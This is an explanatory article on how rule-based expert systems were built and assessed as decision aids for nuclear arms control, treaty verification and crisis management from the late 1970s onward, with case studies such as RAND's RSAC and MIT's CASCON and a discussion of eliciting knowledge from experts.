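# Expert systems as decision aids for nuclear arms control and crisis management

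## What an expert system is, and why nuclear analysts turned to it

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying human experts' rules to the facts of a case. From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, researchers and governments tried to build such programs for nuclear arms control and nuclear crises. Some were meant to assess treaty proposals or help monitor compliance. Others were meant to warn of an attack, or to model what American and Soviet leaders would do as a war approached. They were usually intended as decision aids, which inform or advise a person who keeps the authority to decide.

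Expert systems grew out of the limits of search, the method on which early artificial intelligence (AI) programs largely relied. These programs generated possible solutions and looked through them for a good one. That worked for puzzles and simple games, but in real problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of factors. According to Gevarter's *An Overview of Expert Systems* (1982), researchers came to think during the 1970s that knowledge of the subject often mattered more than the method of search. He cites a chess example from Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field. The ending of king and knight against king and rook has roughly two million positions, yet some 30 well-chosen rules are enough for expert play. Chess is an easier subject for this approach than nuclear strategy because anyone can check whether a chess move wins, while nuclear strategy has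 no comparable test.

### The parts of an expert system

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose definition Gevarter quotes, divided an expert's knowledge into facts and heuristics. The whole field shares the facts, while the heuristics are mostly private "rules of good guessing" that come with experience. In arms control, the facts include the text of a treaty, and the heuristics include a veteran negotiator's sense of which ambiguous clause will cause trouble later.

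An expert system stores facts and rules in a knowledge base. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion or take this action". The inference engine selects rules and applies them to the case, keeping the details of the case and its conclusions so far in a working memory. Most systems also have an explanation facility, which lets the user ask how the program reached its answer.

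The main novelty of expert systems was keeping knowledge separate from the code that used it. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, describe how they learned to do this from DENDRAL, an early chemistry program. Its first version had the atomic weight of carbon written into a function, so each new element meant editing the program. Moving the weights to a separate table made adding an element trivial. In principle, an arms control analyst could likewise change a rule about missile tests without changing the code that applies it.

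Three rules about a freezer are enough to show the engine at work:

1. If the oven clock is blinking, then the power failed overnight.
2. If the power failed overnight and the ice cubes have frozen into one lump, then the food in the freezer thawed.
3. If the food in the freezer thawed and it includes raw chicken, then throw the chicken away.

In forward chaining, the engine works from facts to conclusions. Suppose a householder types in three facts: the clock is blinking, the ice is one lump, and there is raw chicken in the freezer. The engine compares these facts with its rules. At first only rule 1 matches in full, so the engine adds that rule's conclusion, that the power failed, to the working memory. This completes the conditions of rule 2, so the engine records that the food thawed. Rule 3 now applies, and the engine displays its advice.

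Backward chaining starts with a possible conclusion and works back to the facts. The householder enters no facts and asks only whether to throw the chicken away. The engine finds rule 3, which has that conclusion, and tries to establish its conditions. Rule 2 would establish the thaw, but it requires a power failure, which rule 1 would establish if the clock were blinking. No rule concludes anything about the clock, so the program has to ask the householder. It then asks about the ice and the chicken, after which it can answer.

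As Gevarter explains, a forward-chaining engine without good guidance derives everything it can, including conclusions nobody needs. A backward-chaining engine has trouble when several conditions must hold together, because the number of combinations to search can grow very rapidly. Designers often combine the two methods. Warning of an attack looks like a problem for forward chaining, since reports arrive without being requested, while determining whether a particular test broke a treaty is a problem for backward chaining.

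The explanation facility can display rule 1 if the householder asks why the clock matters, and list all three rules in order if she asks how the program reached its advice. Buchanan and Shortliffe wanted this transparency so that people who know the subject but not the programming could find and criticise faulty rules. The program can use only the rules it has been given. An oven clock with a backup battery never blinks, so rule 1 never applies and the program gives no advice, even though the chicken is spoiled.

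Many rules hold only most of the time, so builders often attach a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. For MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, the expert rated each new rule from 1 to 10. In one of Buchanan and Shortliffe's examples, the expert gives a rule for identifying a bacterium a 9, and the program stores 0.9. MYCIN calculated the factor for a conclusion by multiplying the rule's factor by that of its least certain condition. If rule 1 has a factor of 0.8 (someone may have unplugged the oven), rule 2 has 0.9, rule 3 has 1, and all three facts are certain, the power failure gets 0.8, and the thaw and the advice each get 0.72. The factors assigned to rules are judgements, not measured frequencies. MYCIN's experts found them hard to assign, and some wanted to see similar rules before choosing a number.

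### Simulations, and programs that learn

A numerical simulation calculates outcomes, such as how many silos would survive an attack by a given number of missiles of a given accuracy. A rule-based system is for questions without an agreed formula, such as whether a wavering ally should make a government more cautious. Purdue University's teaching guide *Building Expert Systems* makes a similar distinction. It recommends expert systems for ill-structured problems that still call for a human expert, and sees little need for them where an algorithm or statistical method already describes the problem. The two approaches can be combined. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a war gaming system that used combat simulations for the fighting and AI models, some of them expert systems, for the players.

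Other programs learn by finding patterns in a large file of past cases, which the builder supplies instead of interviewing an expert. Buchanan and Shortliffe already mention hospital records and service reports on broken machines as suitable material. There have been only a handful of nuclear crises and no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so writing rules by hand was close to the only choice in this field.

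Today's language models, which learn from enormous bodies of text, have changed that. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes open-ended war games in which these models play alongside or against people. No one wrote down the rule that produces a simulated player's move, so it can't be printed out and disputed.

### Five steps in building one

*Building Expert Systems* (1983), a handbook edited by Hayes-Roth, Waterman and Lenat, set out the usual sequence for building an expert system: identification, conceptualization, formalization, implementation and testing. The central figure is the knowledge engineer, who questions the experts and writes the rules.

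Identification defines the problem, the program's users, the expert who will supply the knowledge, and the time and money available. Purdue University advises keeping the problem narrow and choosing an expert whose employer will release him from other duties. In conceptualization, the engineer works out which decisions the expert makes, what information he uses, and how the main ideas relate to each other. The engineer does this mostly through interviews, often covering three to five problem cases per session. Formalization organizes the results into a structure, commonly a set of decision trees, and specifies what the program should ask the user and in what order. Implementation turns that structure into a working prototype in code.

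The last step is testing, which involves two checks. Verification, in the common engineering sense, establishes that the program runs as its designers specified. Validation checks whether the advice is right for its purpose. A program that correctly applies a bad rule can pass verification but fail validation.

In practice, builders repeat this sequence many times because, as Buchanan and Shortliffe put it, the knowledge is impossible to define "as one complete block". Paul Davis, a physicist and defence analyst, directed the largest of the nuclear projects. In *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (1984), he wryly describes the textbook method, in which the engineer finds "a tame expert" and "bleeds the expert dry of rules", a method that assumes an expert exists.

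### The nuclear setting

A treaty limit is a ceiling or a ban that states accept on their weapons. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 and the United States never ratified, set an initial ceiling of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side. Verification means establishing whether the other side is keeping to such limits. For most of this period the two governments relied on national technical means, which are satellites, radars and other instruments that a state operates itself, without sending inspectors into the other's territory. These instruments produce photographs and signals, and analysts must judge whether a new silo or an odd missile test amounts to a violation. An expert system offered a possible way to capture that judgement.

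A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a serious danger of war and have little time to decide. Escalation means raising the level of a conflict by extending it to new regions or using more destructive weapons, especially nuclear ones. Davis thought escalation decisions were well suited to rules because policymakers make these decisions largely by rough qualitative judgement, based on values, psychology and a general impression of the numbers.

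### What was wrong with the existing methods

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed American methods of analysing nuclear strategy and found two traditions, each with a serious defect. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) describes the board's criticisms.

The first tradition was the war game, in which teams of people play the two sides. Games are rich in context, since players worry about political consequences and the opponent's reply, and unexpected events fit easily into the story. But different teams respond differently to the same scenario, so an analyst cannot easily generalize from one game. The analyst also cannot simply ask a team to try another move, because the players now know how the first one turned out. Davis adds that the games were slow and expensive, and that playing one gave nobody a good sense of what a different person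 as president would have done.

Analytic models had the opposite fault. An analyst could run one a hundred times, changing a single number each time to see how the result changed, but could not vary behaviour because the models contained hardly any. According to Shukiar, such studies often amounted to counting weapons or calculating the outcome of a missile exchange. He concedes in a footnote that he is overstating, since a modeller can build in several possible enemy responses and choose among them. Such a model still cannot change its approach in response to earlier events, as a human team can.

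The Board recommended a method combining the two. The Department of Defense asked for ideas in 1979, and work began in April 1980 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California with long experience of nuclear strategy. According to Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, the backers were the Defense Nuclear Agency and the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment, whose office compares American and foreign military strength. The programme became the RAND Strategy Assessment Center (RSAC), which replaced the human teams with rule-based models of the American, Soviet and other governments and simulated the fighting. A first demonstration in January 1981 persuaded officials to continue, and a prototype was running by 1985.

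Rules answered the Board's complaint fairly directly. They give the same decisions from the same starting point, so an analyst can replace a cautious Soviet leadership with a reckless one, change nothing else, and compare the results. Davis and Winnefeld also valued rules because writing one requires stating an assumption that a player in a human game could leave unspoken. The assumption can still be false, and a model of the Soviet leadership based on it can produce the same wrong decision every time.

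Davis said that the RSAC simulation as a whole was not an expert system, though it had expert-system components. His reasons included its size (thousands of rules), the difficulty of measuring its performance, and the lack of experts, since no one had fought a nuclear war or even a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

### The boom and its end

The RSAC took shape while expert systems were in fashion. In 1982 Gevarter called them probably the "hottest" topic in AI, and his list of suitable applications included intelligence analysis, command and control, and targeting. They were just then moving from university laboratories into commercial use. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, launched its Strategic Computing programme to bring machine intelligence into military use. The programme's planned demonstrations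 included a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

Arms control researchers also took up the subject. In 1987 SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Allan Din, and presented it as the first broad overview of machine intelligence in international security. Its contributors came from six countries. Several chapters cover weapons and strategy, including one on the Strategic Computing programme and one on the software problems of missile defence. The last part covers arms control, with chapters on computers in treaty monitoring, on the game theory of verification and, by Davis, on simulating nuclear strategy. It ends with ARMCO-1, Din's own expert system for nuclear arms control. The book's range reflects fairly well how broad the interest was, though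 the field was small enough for one volume to cover much of it.

By then specialists were already uneasy, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) complained in *Expert Systems* that the names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped to raise "unrealistic expectations". They compared those expectations with the results of actual projects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), by the Dutch security institute HCSS, dates the "second AI winter", a general slump in the field, to 1987–1993.

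The reasons the nuclear work in particular lost momentum have to be partly inferred. The slump probably made money and talent harder to find. The end of the Cold War must have mattered at least as much, because once the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, rules about how its leaders would fight a world war no longer applied to anyone. Disappointment among the work's leaders does not seem to be the explanation, since Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, still saw "even revolutionary" potential in models of Soviet decision-making. Interest has since revived, and Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, discuss using AI in war games between states with weapons of mass destruction, including decision aids for the players.

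## Deciding whether a task suits an expert system

Nuclear strategy was an unpromising subject by the standards of the people who built expert systems. Pennock (1991), in *Artificial Intelligence Technology Assessment for the U.S. Army Depot System Command*, was mainly concerned with the kind of expertise that a car mechanic or a doctor has. Pennock contrasted this with broad, poorly defined areas, such as international relations and history, where knowledge and performance are hard to measure.

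Arms control, however, includes many different tasks. Identifying a Soviet radar from its signal is fairly close to a mechanic's work, but advising a president on whether to put bombers on alert is not. It makes more sense to judge each task separately, which a builder can do with six tests.

### The six tests

A task suits an expert system only if experts on it exist and broadly agree. If two experts would answer the same case differently, the knowledge engineer has to choose between them or write rules that contradict each other. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, reports a contrasting view from Andrew Cromarty, whose company built expert systems for the American military. Cromarty thought some harder problems would need full automation precisely because no human expertise exists. That may be true of other kinds of program, but an expert system's rules have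 to come from experts.

The task must also be narrow, because the program has no rule for a situation that its builders did not foresee. But it shouldn't be so simple that an ordinary algorithm would do. For example, checking 2,350 launchers against the SALT II ceiling of 2,400 doesn't call for an expert system, because it takes only one subtraction. A more suitable task is deciding whether an odd missile test involved a new type of missile, since that requires an expert's judgment.

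The user must also be able to observe the facts the rules call for. A mechanic can see that the headlights are dim, but an arms control analyst often wants to know what a foreign government intends, which satellite photographs can't show. If the user has to guess at those intentions, the program's advice will be a guess too, even if all its rules are correct.

Someone must also be able to check later whether the system's answers were right. One of Pennock's example rules gives a 92% chance that a car's battery needs charging if the lights are dim and the radio is weak. A garage could test that figure by checking the batteries of a hundred such cars, but nobody could run a similar test on a rule that gives a 92% chance that a nuclear threat is a bluff.

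The field should change slowly, since people have to rewrite the rules whenever it changes. Mike McCown of the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, thought this was the main weakness of existing systems. In a newsletter article that Marsh quotes, McCown complained that the systems could not deal with new information unless someone had programmed them to, even if it resembled information they already held. Experts and engineers therefore had to update the knowledge base continuously, which he called "unacceptable" in a rapidly changing world.

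Finally, people need enough time to catch errors before they do harm. Pennock notes that every field has an accepted rate of error, and a weather forecaster can acceptably be wrong more often than someone running a nuclear power plant, but the time available matters as much as the rate. A misread treaty clause can sit in a draft memo for weeks, where a colleague may well notice it, while a false warning of a missile attack leaves only minutes to find the mistake.

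A builder can learn a lot about a task before anyone pays for a full system. Michael Crone and David Hall, who worked for two defence contractors, wanted the government to buy expert systems in two phases. In the first, the contractor would model the requirements and try to prove that the concept worked. If it didn't, the government would stop there.

### Six proposed uses

The table applies the tests to six uses that researchers have proposed. The ratings are judgements, and a particular design could do better or worse than the ratings in its row.

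| Proposed use | Experts exist and agree | Narrow task | Observable inputs | Answers checkable later | Field changes slowly | Errors caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing treaty proposals | Partly: they agree on weapon counts, less on what makes a good treaty | Yes | Yes: texts and force numbers | Partly: the counts, but not the merits | Partly: positions shift during talks | Yes: talks take months or years |
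| Judging compliance | Partly: they dispute unclear clauses | Yes, if the program takes one clause at a time | Partly: states conceal things | Partly, and often years later | Partly: weapons change faster than treaty texts | Usually |
| Analysing monitoring data | Yes, for familiar signals | Yes | Yes | Often | Partly: new equipment appears | Yes, if an analyst reviews the result |
| Retrieving past conflicts | Partly: historians disagree about causes | Yes | Partly: easier for old conflicts than for a current one | Partly: the facts, but not whether the comparison is apt | Partly: old lessons can expire | Yes: the user can read about the case |
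| Warning of attack | Partly: on sensors, but not on a real nuclear attack | Partly: sensors yes, intentions no | Partly | Partly: false alarms come to light, but there has been no nuclear missile attack to detect | No | Rarely |
| Advising or simulating leaders | No, for nuclear war | No | No, for intentions | Rarely | No | No in a live crisis, yes in a simulation |

None of the uses fully passes every test. Analysing monitoring data comes closest, and the ratings are worse for tasks that depend less on measurements and more on what someone is thinking.

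The importance of each test depends on the use. A program that compares treaty proposals can be useful despite some disagreement among experts, because its users have months to question its results. A warning system with excellent rules about radar might still be dangerous, because nobody would have time to find the one bad rule.

### Signals and nuclear material

Marsh describes a program that did the most suitable kind of task. Cromarty's company, Advanced Decision Systems, built the Science and Technology Analyst's Assistant to examine reports of Soviet radar signals for evidence of a technological breakthrough. It helped a junior analyst decide whether a known radar had produced a signal and, if not, how the signal differed from known signals. The company delivered a prototype to a customer in American intelligence.

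This task suits an expert system because the inputs are measurements and a senior analyst can repeat the comparison. Breakthroughs are harder to handle because a new type of radar matches nothing in the knowledge base. The program can describe how the radar differs from known ones, but the analyst has to work out what the difference means. Similar reasoning applies to other monitoring work, such as distinguishing underground nuclear tests from earthquakes.

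Nuclear safeguards look suitable for much the same reasons. Safeguards are the records, seals, cameras and other measures that protect nuclear material from theft or secret diversion into weapons. Chapman (1986), in *Expert System Characteristics and Potential Applications in Safeguards*, expected that expert systems would spread considerably over the next three to five years and would "undoubtedly" reach safeguards. The systems he had in mind would have the usual certainty factors and explanations, as well as rules that took account of priority, cost and risk.

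Suppose, for example, that a container of nuclear material weighs 200 grams less than its recorded weight. One such rule might attribute the difference to the scale if nobody has calibrated it recently. Another might require staff to open the container at once if its seal is broken. A third might rank the suspicious containers so that staff begin with the most dangerous material.

Staff can easily catch many errors by weighing a container again. They would also learn quickly whether the rule about scales was reliable, since scales go wrong fairly often. Rules about thieves are harder to check because theft is rare and thieves try to make their thefts look like innocent mistakes.

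Chapman suggested using expert systems for training, operations, management, design, evaluation and running particular equipment. Most of these seem to be technical or administrative jobs, very different from the political judgement that a government has cheated. His proposal was conceptual, and he illustrated it with simple rule-based systems.

### Looking up past conflicts

The computer's task was simpler in CASCON, the Computer-Aided System for Analyzing Conflict, than in most later proposals. Lincoln Bloomfield and Robert Beattie developed CASCON at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with money from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *CASCON Project*, a record of the data, Bloomfield and Beattie (1992) call it an experimental system for storing and retrieving information. It was for policy analysts dealing with developing conflicts. The data cover local conflicts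 for 52 nations between 1945 and 1969 and include about 500 factors.

Experts supplied CASCON's knowledge by coding factors for each conflict, such as whether an outside power was arming one side. An analyst worried about a new border dispute could look for earlier conflicts with similar features and read how they developed. The analyst then had to decide, without the program's help, whether the comparison was a good one. CASCON is therefore closer to a database than to an expert system in the strict sense, because the experts' judgement is in the coding and not in rules that lead to advice.

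That modest role helps CASCON with several of the tests. The task is narrow, and a user who gets a silly comparison can see why it's silly. But the user may not notice a weakness in the coding. The experts usually knew how a conflict had ended when they coded it, so an arms shipment may have looked more important to them if a war had followed. The material also limits what an analyst can learn about nuclear crises, because the conflicts are local and none was a nuclear war.

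CASCON began as an experiment for policy analysts and was later used in university teaching. *Managing International Conflict* (Bloomfield and Moulton, 1997) combined the software and database with a textbook. By then the system had grown, and MIT's *Instructor's Guide to Teaching with CASCON* describes 85 short histories, each coded for hundreds of factors. The guide suggests introducing CASCON halfway through a semester, "when a course may need livening up", and also recommends it for graduate research.

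*Programming for Peace* (Trappl, 2006) describes Mefford's 1986 program, which dealt with Soviet responses to crises in Eastern Europe, especially the 1968 crisis in Czechoslovakia. The program matched histories against cases and combined them into composite precedents, which represented possible future courses of action. A composite precedent could suggest something that no single case contains, but it is also harder to check, because the user can't look up how it turned out.

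### Trappl's three projects

Robert Trappl, of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Vienna, wanted to use AI to make nuclear war less likely. Defence agencies had supported AI research since the 1950s, hoping to fight wars better. Trappl thought that researchers who believed their field could produce results should also try to help people prevent or end wars.

Trappl (1986), in *Reducing International Tension and Improving Mutual Understanding Through Artificial Intelligence*, proposed three projects for American and Soviet scientists to develop jointly: an intercultural knowledge base, a program to translate between English and Russian, and an expert system for handling crises. All three were still only ideas, and they do very differently on the tests of whether a task suits an expert system.

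Translation has plenty of experts, and any bilingual official can check a sentence. But the task is not at all narrow, because a translator needs to know about the world as well as grammar. For instance, the Russian word *kontrol'* often means inspection or checking. A program that always translated it as "control" could turn an offer to accept inspectors into an offer to give up command of the weapons.

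The knowledge base could have recorded differences of this kind without the two sides agreeing about policy, since it could store what each of them meant by a term such as "parity" or "first strike". The plan for joint development was sensible because a computer model is more likely to help settle a dispute if all the parties accept it, understand it at some level and feel that they own the process. The risk is that each government would try to fill the knowledge base with statements that suited its own position.

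The crisis-handling system was the most ambitious of the projects and had the worst prospects. It would have needed rules about how leaders behave under extreme pressure, and Soviet and American experts would have had to agree on those rules.

Trappl's institute, OFAI, later moved away from asking experts for rules. Its *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars* describes work, beginning in 1992, with databases of real conflicts. The largest effort used Confman, a database that Jacob Bercovitch developed in New Zealand. After the team extended it to the year 2000, it contained 333 conflicts and 5,066 attempts to manage them, for example by mediation. Each attempt had 218 variables.

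The researchers used learning programs to predict which attempts would succeed. Neural networks did significantly better than chance, but their results differed only slightly from those of simpler linear methods. The researchers also computed decision trees, which are branching series of questions, and the tree for 1945–1989 differed significantly from the tree for 1990–2000. This suggests that lessons from the Cold War could have misled a mediator in the 1990s, which is useful evidence on whether the field changes slowly enough for an expert system.

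The institute also began building an interface that would find the five past cases most similar to a current crisis. A decision-maker could then see what had worked in those cases and allow for the differences. Its aim is much closer to CASCON's than to that of a program that tells leaders what to do. OFAI said that the prototype still needed improvement and then testing by experts, although political scientists "seem to like it".

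The rule-based approach survived in some later work. *Expert System for International Crisis Management* (Calduch Cervera and Wörmer Nixdorf, 2015) presented CRISMAN, a Spanish prototype that grew out of a plan to bring computer simulation into research on international relations.

### Soviet work on AI and disarmament

Trappl's projects needed Soviet partners, and some Soviet researchers were already interested in the subject. Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev wrote the chapter "Artificial intelligence and disarmament" for SIPRI's 1987 book. It appears in the part on military and strategic implications, separate from the chapters on arms control applications, and is best classed as a conceptual contribution.

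Sergeev worked at the Institute of the USA and Canada, part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He and three colleagues also worked on a research simulation of the Cuban missile crisis, which Soviet writers called the Caribbean crisis. Researchers can compare a model of a past crisis with what the leaders actually did, although a model that fits one crisis may not be useful in the next.

Soviet AI researchers also doubted how much a computer could take over from people. Kirtchik explains in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that they regarded computers as tools that could extend human abilities, not as thinking machines. From the mid-1960s, Dmitry Pospelov developed situational management, an approach for large, complex systems. He and his colleagues believed that running such systems required knowledge that nobody could strictly formalize.

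Their work was partly a response to the problems of the centrally managed Soviet economy, but if they were right, the difficulty also applies to an expert system for disarmament. Asking a negotiator better questions would not be enough, because some of what the negotiator knows could not become a rule.

A joint project with the Americans would also have faced a practical obstacle, because the Soviet side would have started well behind. Germogen Pospelov, another leading figure in Soviet AI, told the Academy in 1986 that Soviet research in information technology was in a deplorable state compared with that of the leading capitalist countries. He wanted a scientific council for AI, which the Academy set up in 1987.

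### Why advice in a live nuclear crisis fails

An invented rule illustrates the problem: "If the other side disperses its bombers but its leaders stay in the capital, then treat the dispersal as a signal and not as preparation for an attack." The rule sounds reasonable, and an experienced official might well suggest it.

The official has no experience of nuclear war to draw on, so can base the rule only on an argument about how governments would probably behave. Another expert could argue that leaders planning a surprise attack would deliberately stay in the capital. The task isn't narrow either, because the same dispersal means something different if American bombers took off an hour earlier, or if the other side has just lost contact with a submarine.

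The inputs are uncertain as well. Satellites may show the bombers, but the leaders could be in a bunker that nobody knows about. The rule would be hard to judge even afterwards. If no attack came, perhaps the dispersal really was a signal, or perhaps the response to it deterred an attack. The rule could also suddenly become outdated if the other side gave its leaders a mobile command post. And if the rule was wrong, there might be no chance to correct it.

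The need for speed also creates a technical problem. Crone and Hall concluded that expert systems could not yet direct a battle in real time, but thought later advances might make this possible. Robert McArthur of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which had worked on a dozen or more expert systems, warned that real-time ones were "real hard" to develop.

Warning of attack is a narrower task than advising a leader, but the people responsible for it were also wary of using AI. John Darrah, chief scientist of the Air Force Space Command, which was involved in missile warning, told Marsh that the command would be "very cautious" about using AI for early warning and attack assessment. Much of this work was pattern recognition, which he thought the human brain still did best. The task is harder still when a program has to infer an intention to attack from political and military indicators,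 as the Soviet RYAN model was meant to do.

Proponents can reply that most of these objections apply to a program that makes decisions, whereas a decision aid only has to improve the discussion. Such an aid could list the available options, find earlier crises with similar features, or remind advisers of a question they have forgotten. Pennock lends this reply some support, noting that the most successful AI applications had mostly added to human performance instead of replacing it. Cromarty, despite his interest in full automation, also expected people to keep critical strategic decisions for themselves.

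This reply is reasonable but limited. If the aim is discussion, experts do not have to agree. The program could show two rules about dispersed bombers side by side, with the reasons for each, and let the advisers argue about them. It would not need information about the other side's intentions, because it could prompt the advisers to state their assumptions and what evidence would change their minds.

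The reply works best before a crisis begins, because in planning or an exercise officials have time to disagree with the program and add an option it missed. Researchers could give the same imaginary crisis to several teams, some with the aid and some without, and compare how many serious options each team considered. This would be a fair test of whether the aid had helped the discussion, though it would not establish which option was right.

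In a crisis, someone has to enter the facts into the program while they are changing, and busy advisers have to spend time reading the answers. The program's questions also depend on what its builders anticipated. If it lists four options, a tired group may discuss only those four.

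## Capturing knowledge from officials and analysts

Builders of expert systems for arms control and nuclear crises relied heavily on what officials and analysts could tell them, because they had little chance to watch the work itself. A knowledge engineer can spend a week in a garage learning how a mechanic finds faults, but an arms control analyst may wait months for a suspicious missile test, and nobody can watch an official manage a nuclear war. Because the builders depended so much on these accounts, the way they asked their questions mattered a lot.

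### Methods of elicitation

Knowledge elicitation means drawing out what experts know in a form that can become rules. Hoffman, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, sorts the methods into three groups: analysing experts' usual tasks, interviewing them, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without necessarily asking about it. An arms control project could use all three, starting with whichever method takes the least of the experts' time.

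The engineer can get the vocabulary and many of the facts for the knowledge base from treaty texts, negotiating records and old assessments, without taking any of the officials' or analysts' time. But documents usually record conclusions better than reasoning. An assessment may state that a test probably involved a new missile and omit two other explanations that its author considered and dropped.

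Structured interviews can fill some of these gaps. The engineer prepares questions in advance, such as "What would make you suspect a new missile?", "Which sign do you trust most?" and "What would change your mind?" These interviews work well for definitions, usual procedures and familiar exceptions, which experts can readily state. However, *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification*, a survey of methods, notes that an engineer who is new to the subject has trouble knowing what to ask, and that experts may not remember how they do something that has become automatic.

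Another method is to have the expert think aloud while working through a past case. The transcript, or protocol, shows the order in which the expert looked at the evidence, including false starts that the expert would leave out of an interview. It covers only the cases the expert worked on, and an expert who knows how a case turned out may reason towards that outcome.

Thinking aloud was also the least efficient of the four techniques that Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) compared in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, although builders commonly used it. The other three were structured interviews, card sorts and laddered grids. In a card sort, the expert sorts cards naming examples into piles and explains the piles. In a laddered grid, the engineer builds a hierarchy by repeatedly asking what category something belongs to and what else the category contains. The samples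 were small, with eight experts in each of two fields. Both fields involved classification, so the result applies more directly to an analyst identifying a missile than to an adviser choosing a response in a crisis.

Repertory grids are for finding distinctions that experts use but might not think to mention. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) include them in the small set of techniques that had remained standard since the late 1980s. The engineer names three things, such as dispersing bombers, calling up reservists and recalling an ambassador, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. An expert might answer that a government can reverse the bomber dispersal and the ambassador's recall within a day, but not the call-up. The engineer turns this answer into a scale of how easily an action can be reversed, and asks the expert to rate a dozen other actions on it. The finished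 grid shows which actions the expert considers similar, but not what a government should do about any of them.

Contrived tasks can also show which evidence matters to an expert. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues used three techniques with experts on lighting for industrial inspection. One was a form of "twenty questions", in which the researchers inferred rules from the information the experts requested. A knowledge engineer could try this with a missile analyst by saying only that a test looked odd. If the analyst first asks how many stages the missile had, then where it landed, those facts probably belong near the top of the decision tree, though the engineer still has to guess why the analyst wanted them.

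Critical-incident questions are about one real event. The engineer asks an official who took part in a past crisis to go through it hour by hour, then returns to each decision and asks what the official knew at that point and what else he considered. People can often describe a particular event in more detail than their general approach, so this method is good at finding cues that were never written down. But the official may remember the event as going better than it did. For example, if he knows that the crisis ended peacefully, he may remember being calmer than he was.

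In a seminar game, several specialists talk through an imaginary crisis. RAND's RSAC programme ran several of these games after building prototypes of its model leaders. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, report that some participants had many years of experience in war gaming or policymaking. The games convinced Davis and his colleagues that the prototypes covered most of the issues these participants thought important, a conclusion they called "unabashedly subjective". A group can raise considerations that one expert would miss, but its members may defer to whoever is most senior. Even if they agree on which issues matter, they may not know what a leader would decide.

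### Why the answers may be wrong

Even a cooperative expert may give a false account of his reasoning. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, provides the classic evidence. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have little access to the causes of their judgements and give whatever explanation seems plausible.

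An official might similarly say that he advised caution because of the missile balance, when the mood of the meeting had really influenced him. The engineer would then write a rule about the missile balance. But choosing stockings is a trivial task that takes little deliberate thought. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but that their later explanations are less reliable. This is a good reason to keep the think-aloud method, even though it is inefficient.

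The lack of experience with nuclear war also limited what experts could report. The specialists Davis and colleagues could consult knew about Soviet writings, forces and history. They might know what Soviet manuals prescribed after a nuclear strike on an army, but not how the general secretary would respond to one. Davis and colleagues described their work as largely analytic, meaning that they often reasoned out what a leader might do instead of deriving it from observed cases.

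Officials with useful experience also leave their posts. Davis served in the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981. A knowledge base that takes two years to build may contain the views of people who have already left.

An official who has read the war plans can discuss them only with people who have the right clearance, so the official has to leave out some of the most relevant details when talking to a knowledge engineer who lacks it. If the engineer is cleared, the resulting rules are likely to become secret too, and fewer outsiders can check them for mistakes.

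Published doctrine is easier to obtain, but leaders may not follow it. Davis and colleagues allowed for this in both of their illustrative models. Their American leader, Sam 5, has peacetime policies that might imply using strategic nuclear weapons if a war in Europe went badly and a first, limited nuclear strike failed, but his actual behaviour would depend "sensitively upon circumstances". Their Soviet leader, Ivan K, expands his aims step by step. Davis and colleagues thought the Soviet military staff might hate that approach, but that some political leaders might take it anyway.

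Experts also tend to assume that other people think as they do. In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a guide to eliciting knowledge about the failure of nuclear deterrence, Booker gives the example of Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise. Under Soviet doctrine, an exercise was a useful pretext for a surprise attack, and Soviet leaders suspected that the Americans might think the same way. An American analyst writing rules to represent a Soviet leader could easily make the reverse mistake and give him American assumptions.

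### How well political experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Beginning in the mid-1980s, he collected more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers: no change, more of something, or less of it. Tetlock could therefore compare the experts' estimates with those of someone who knows nothing and gives each answer a probability of one third.

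On average, the experts did roughly as well as that person, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Specialists were hardly better at forecasting in their own field than well-informed outsiders.

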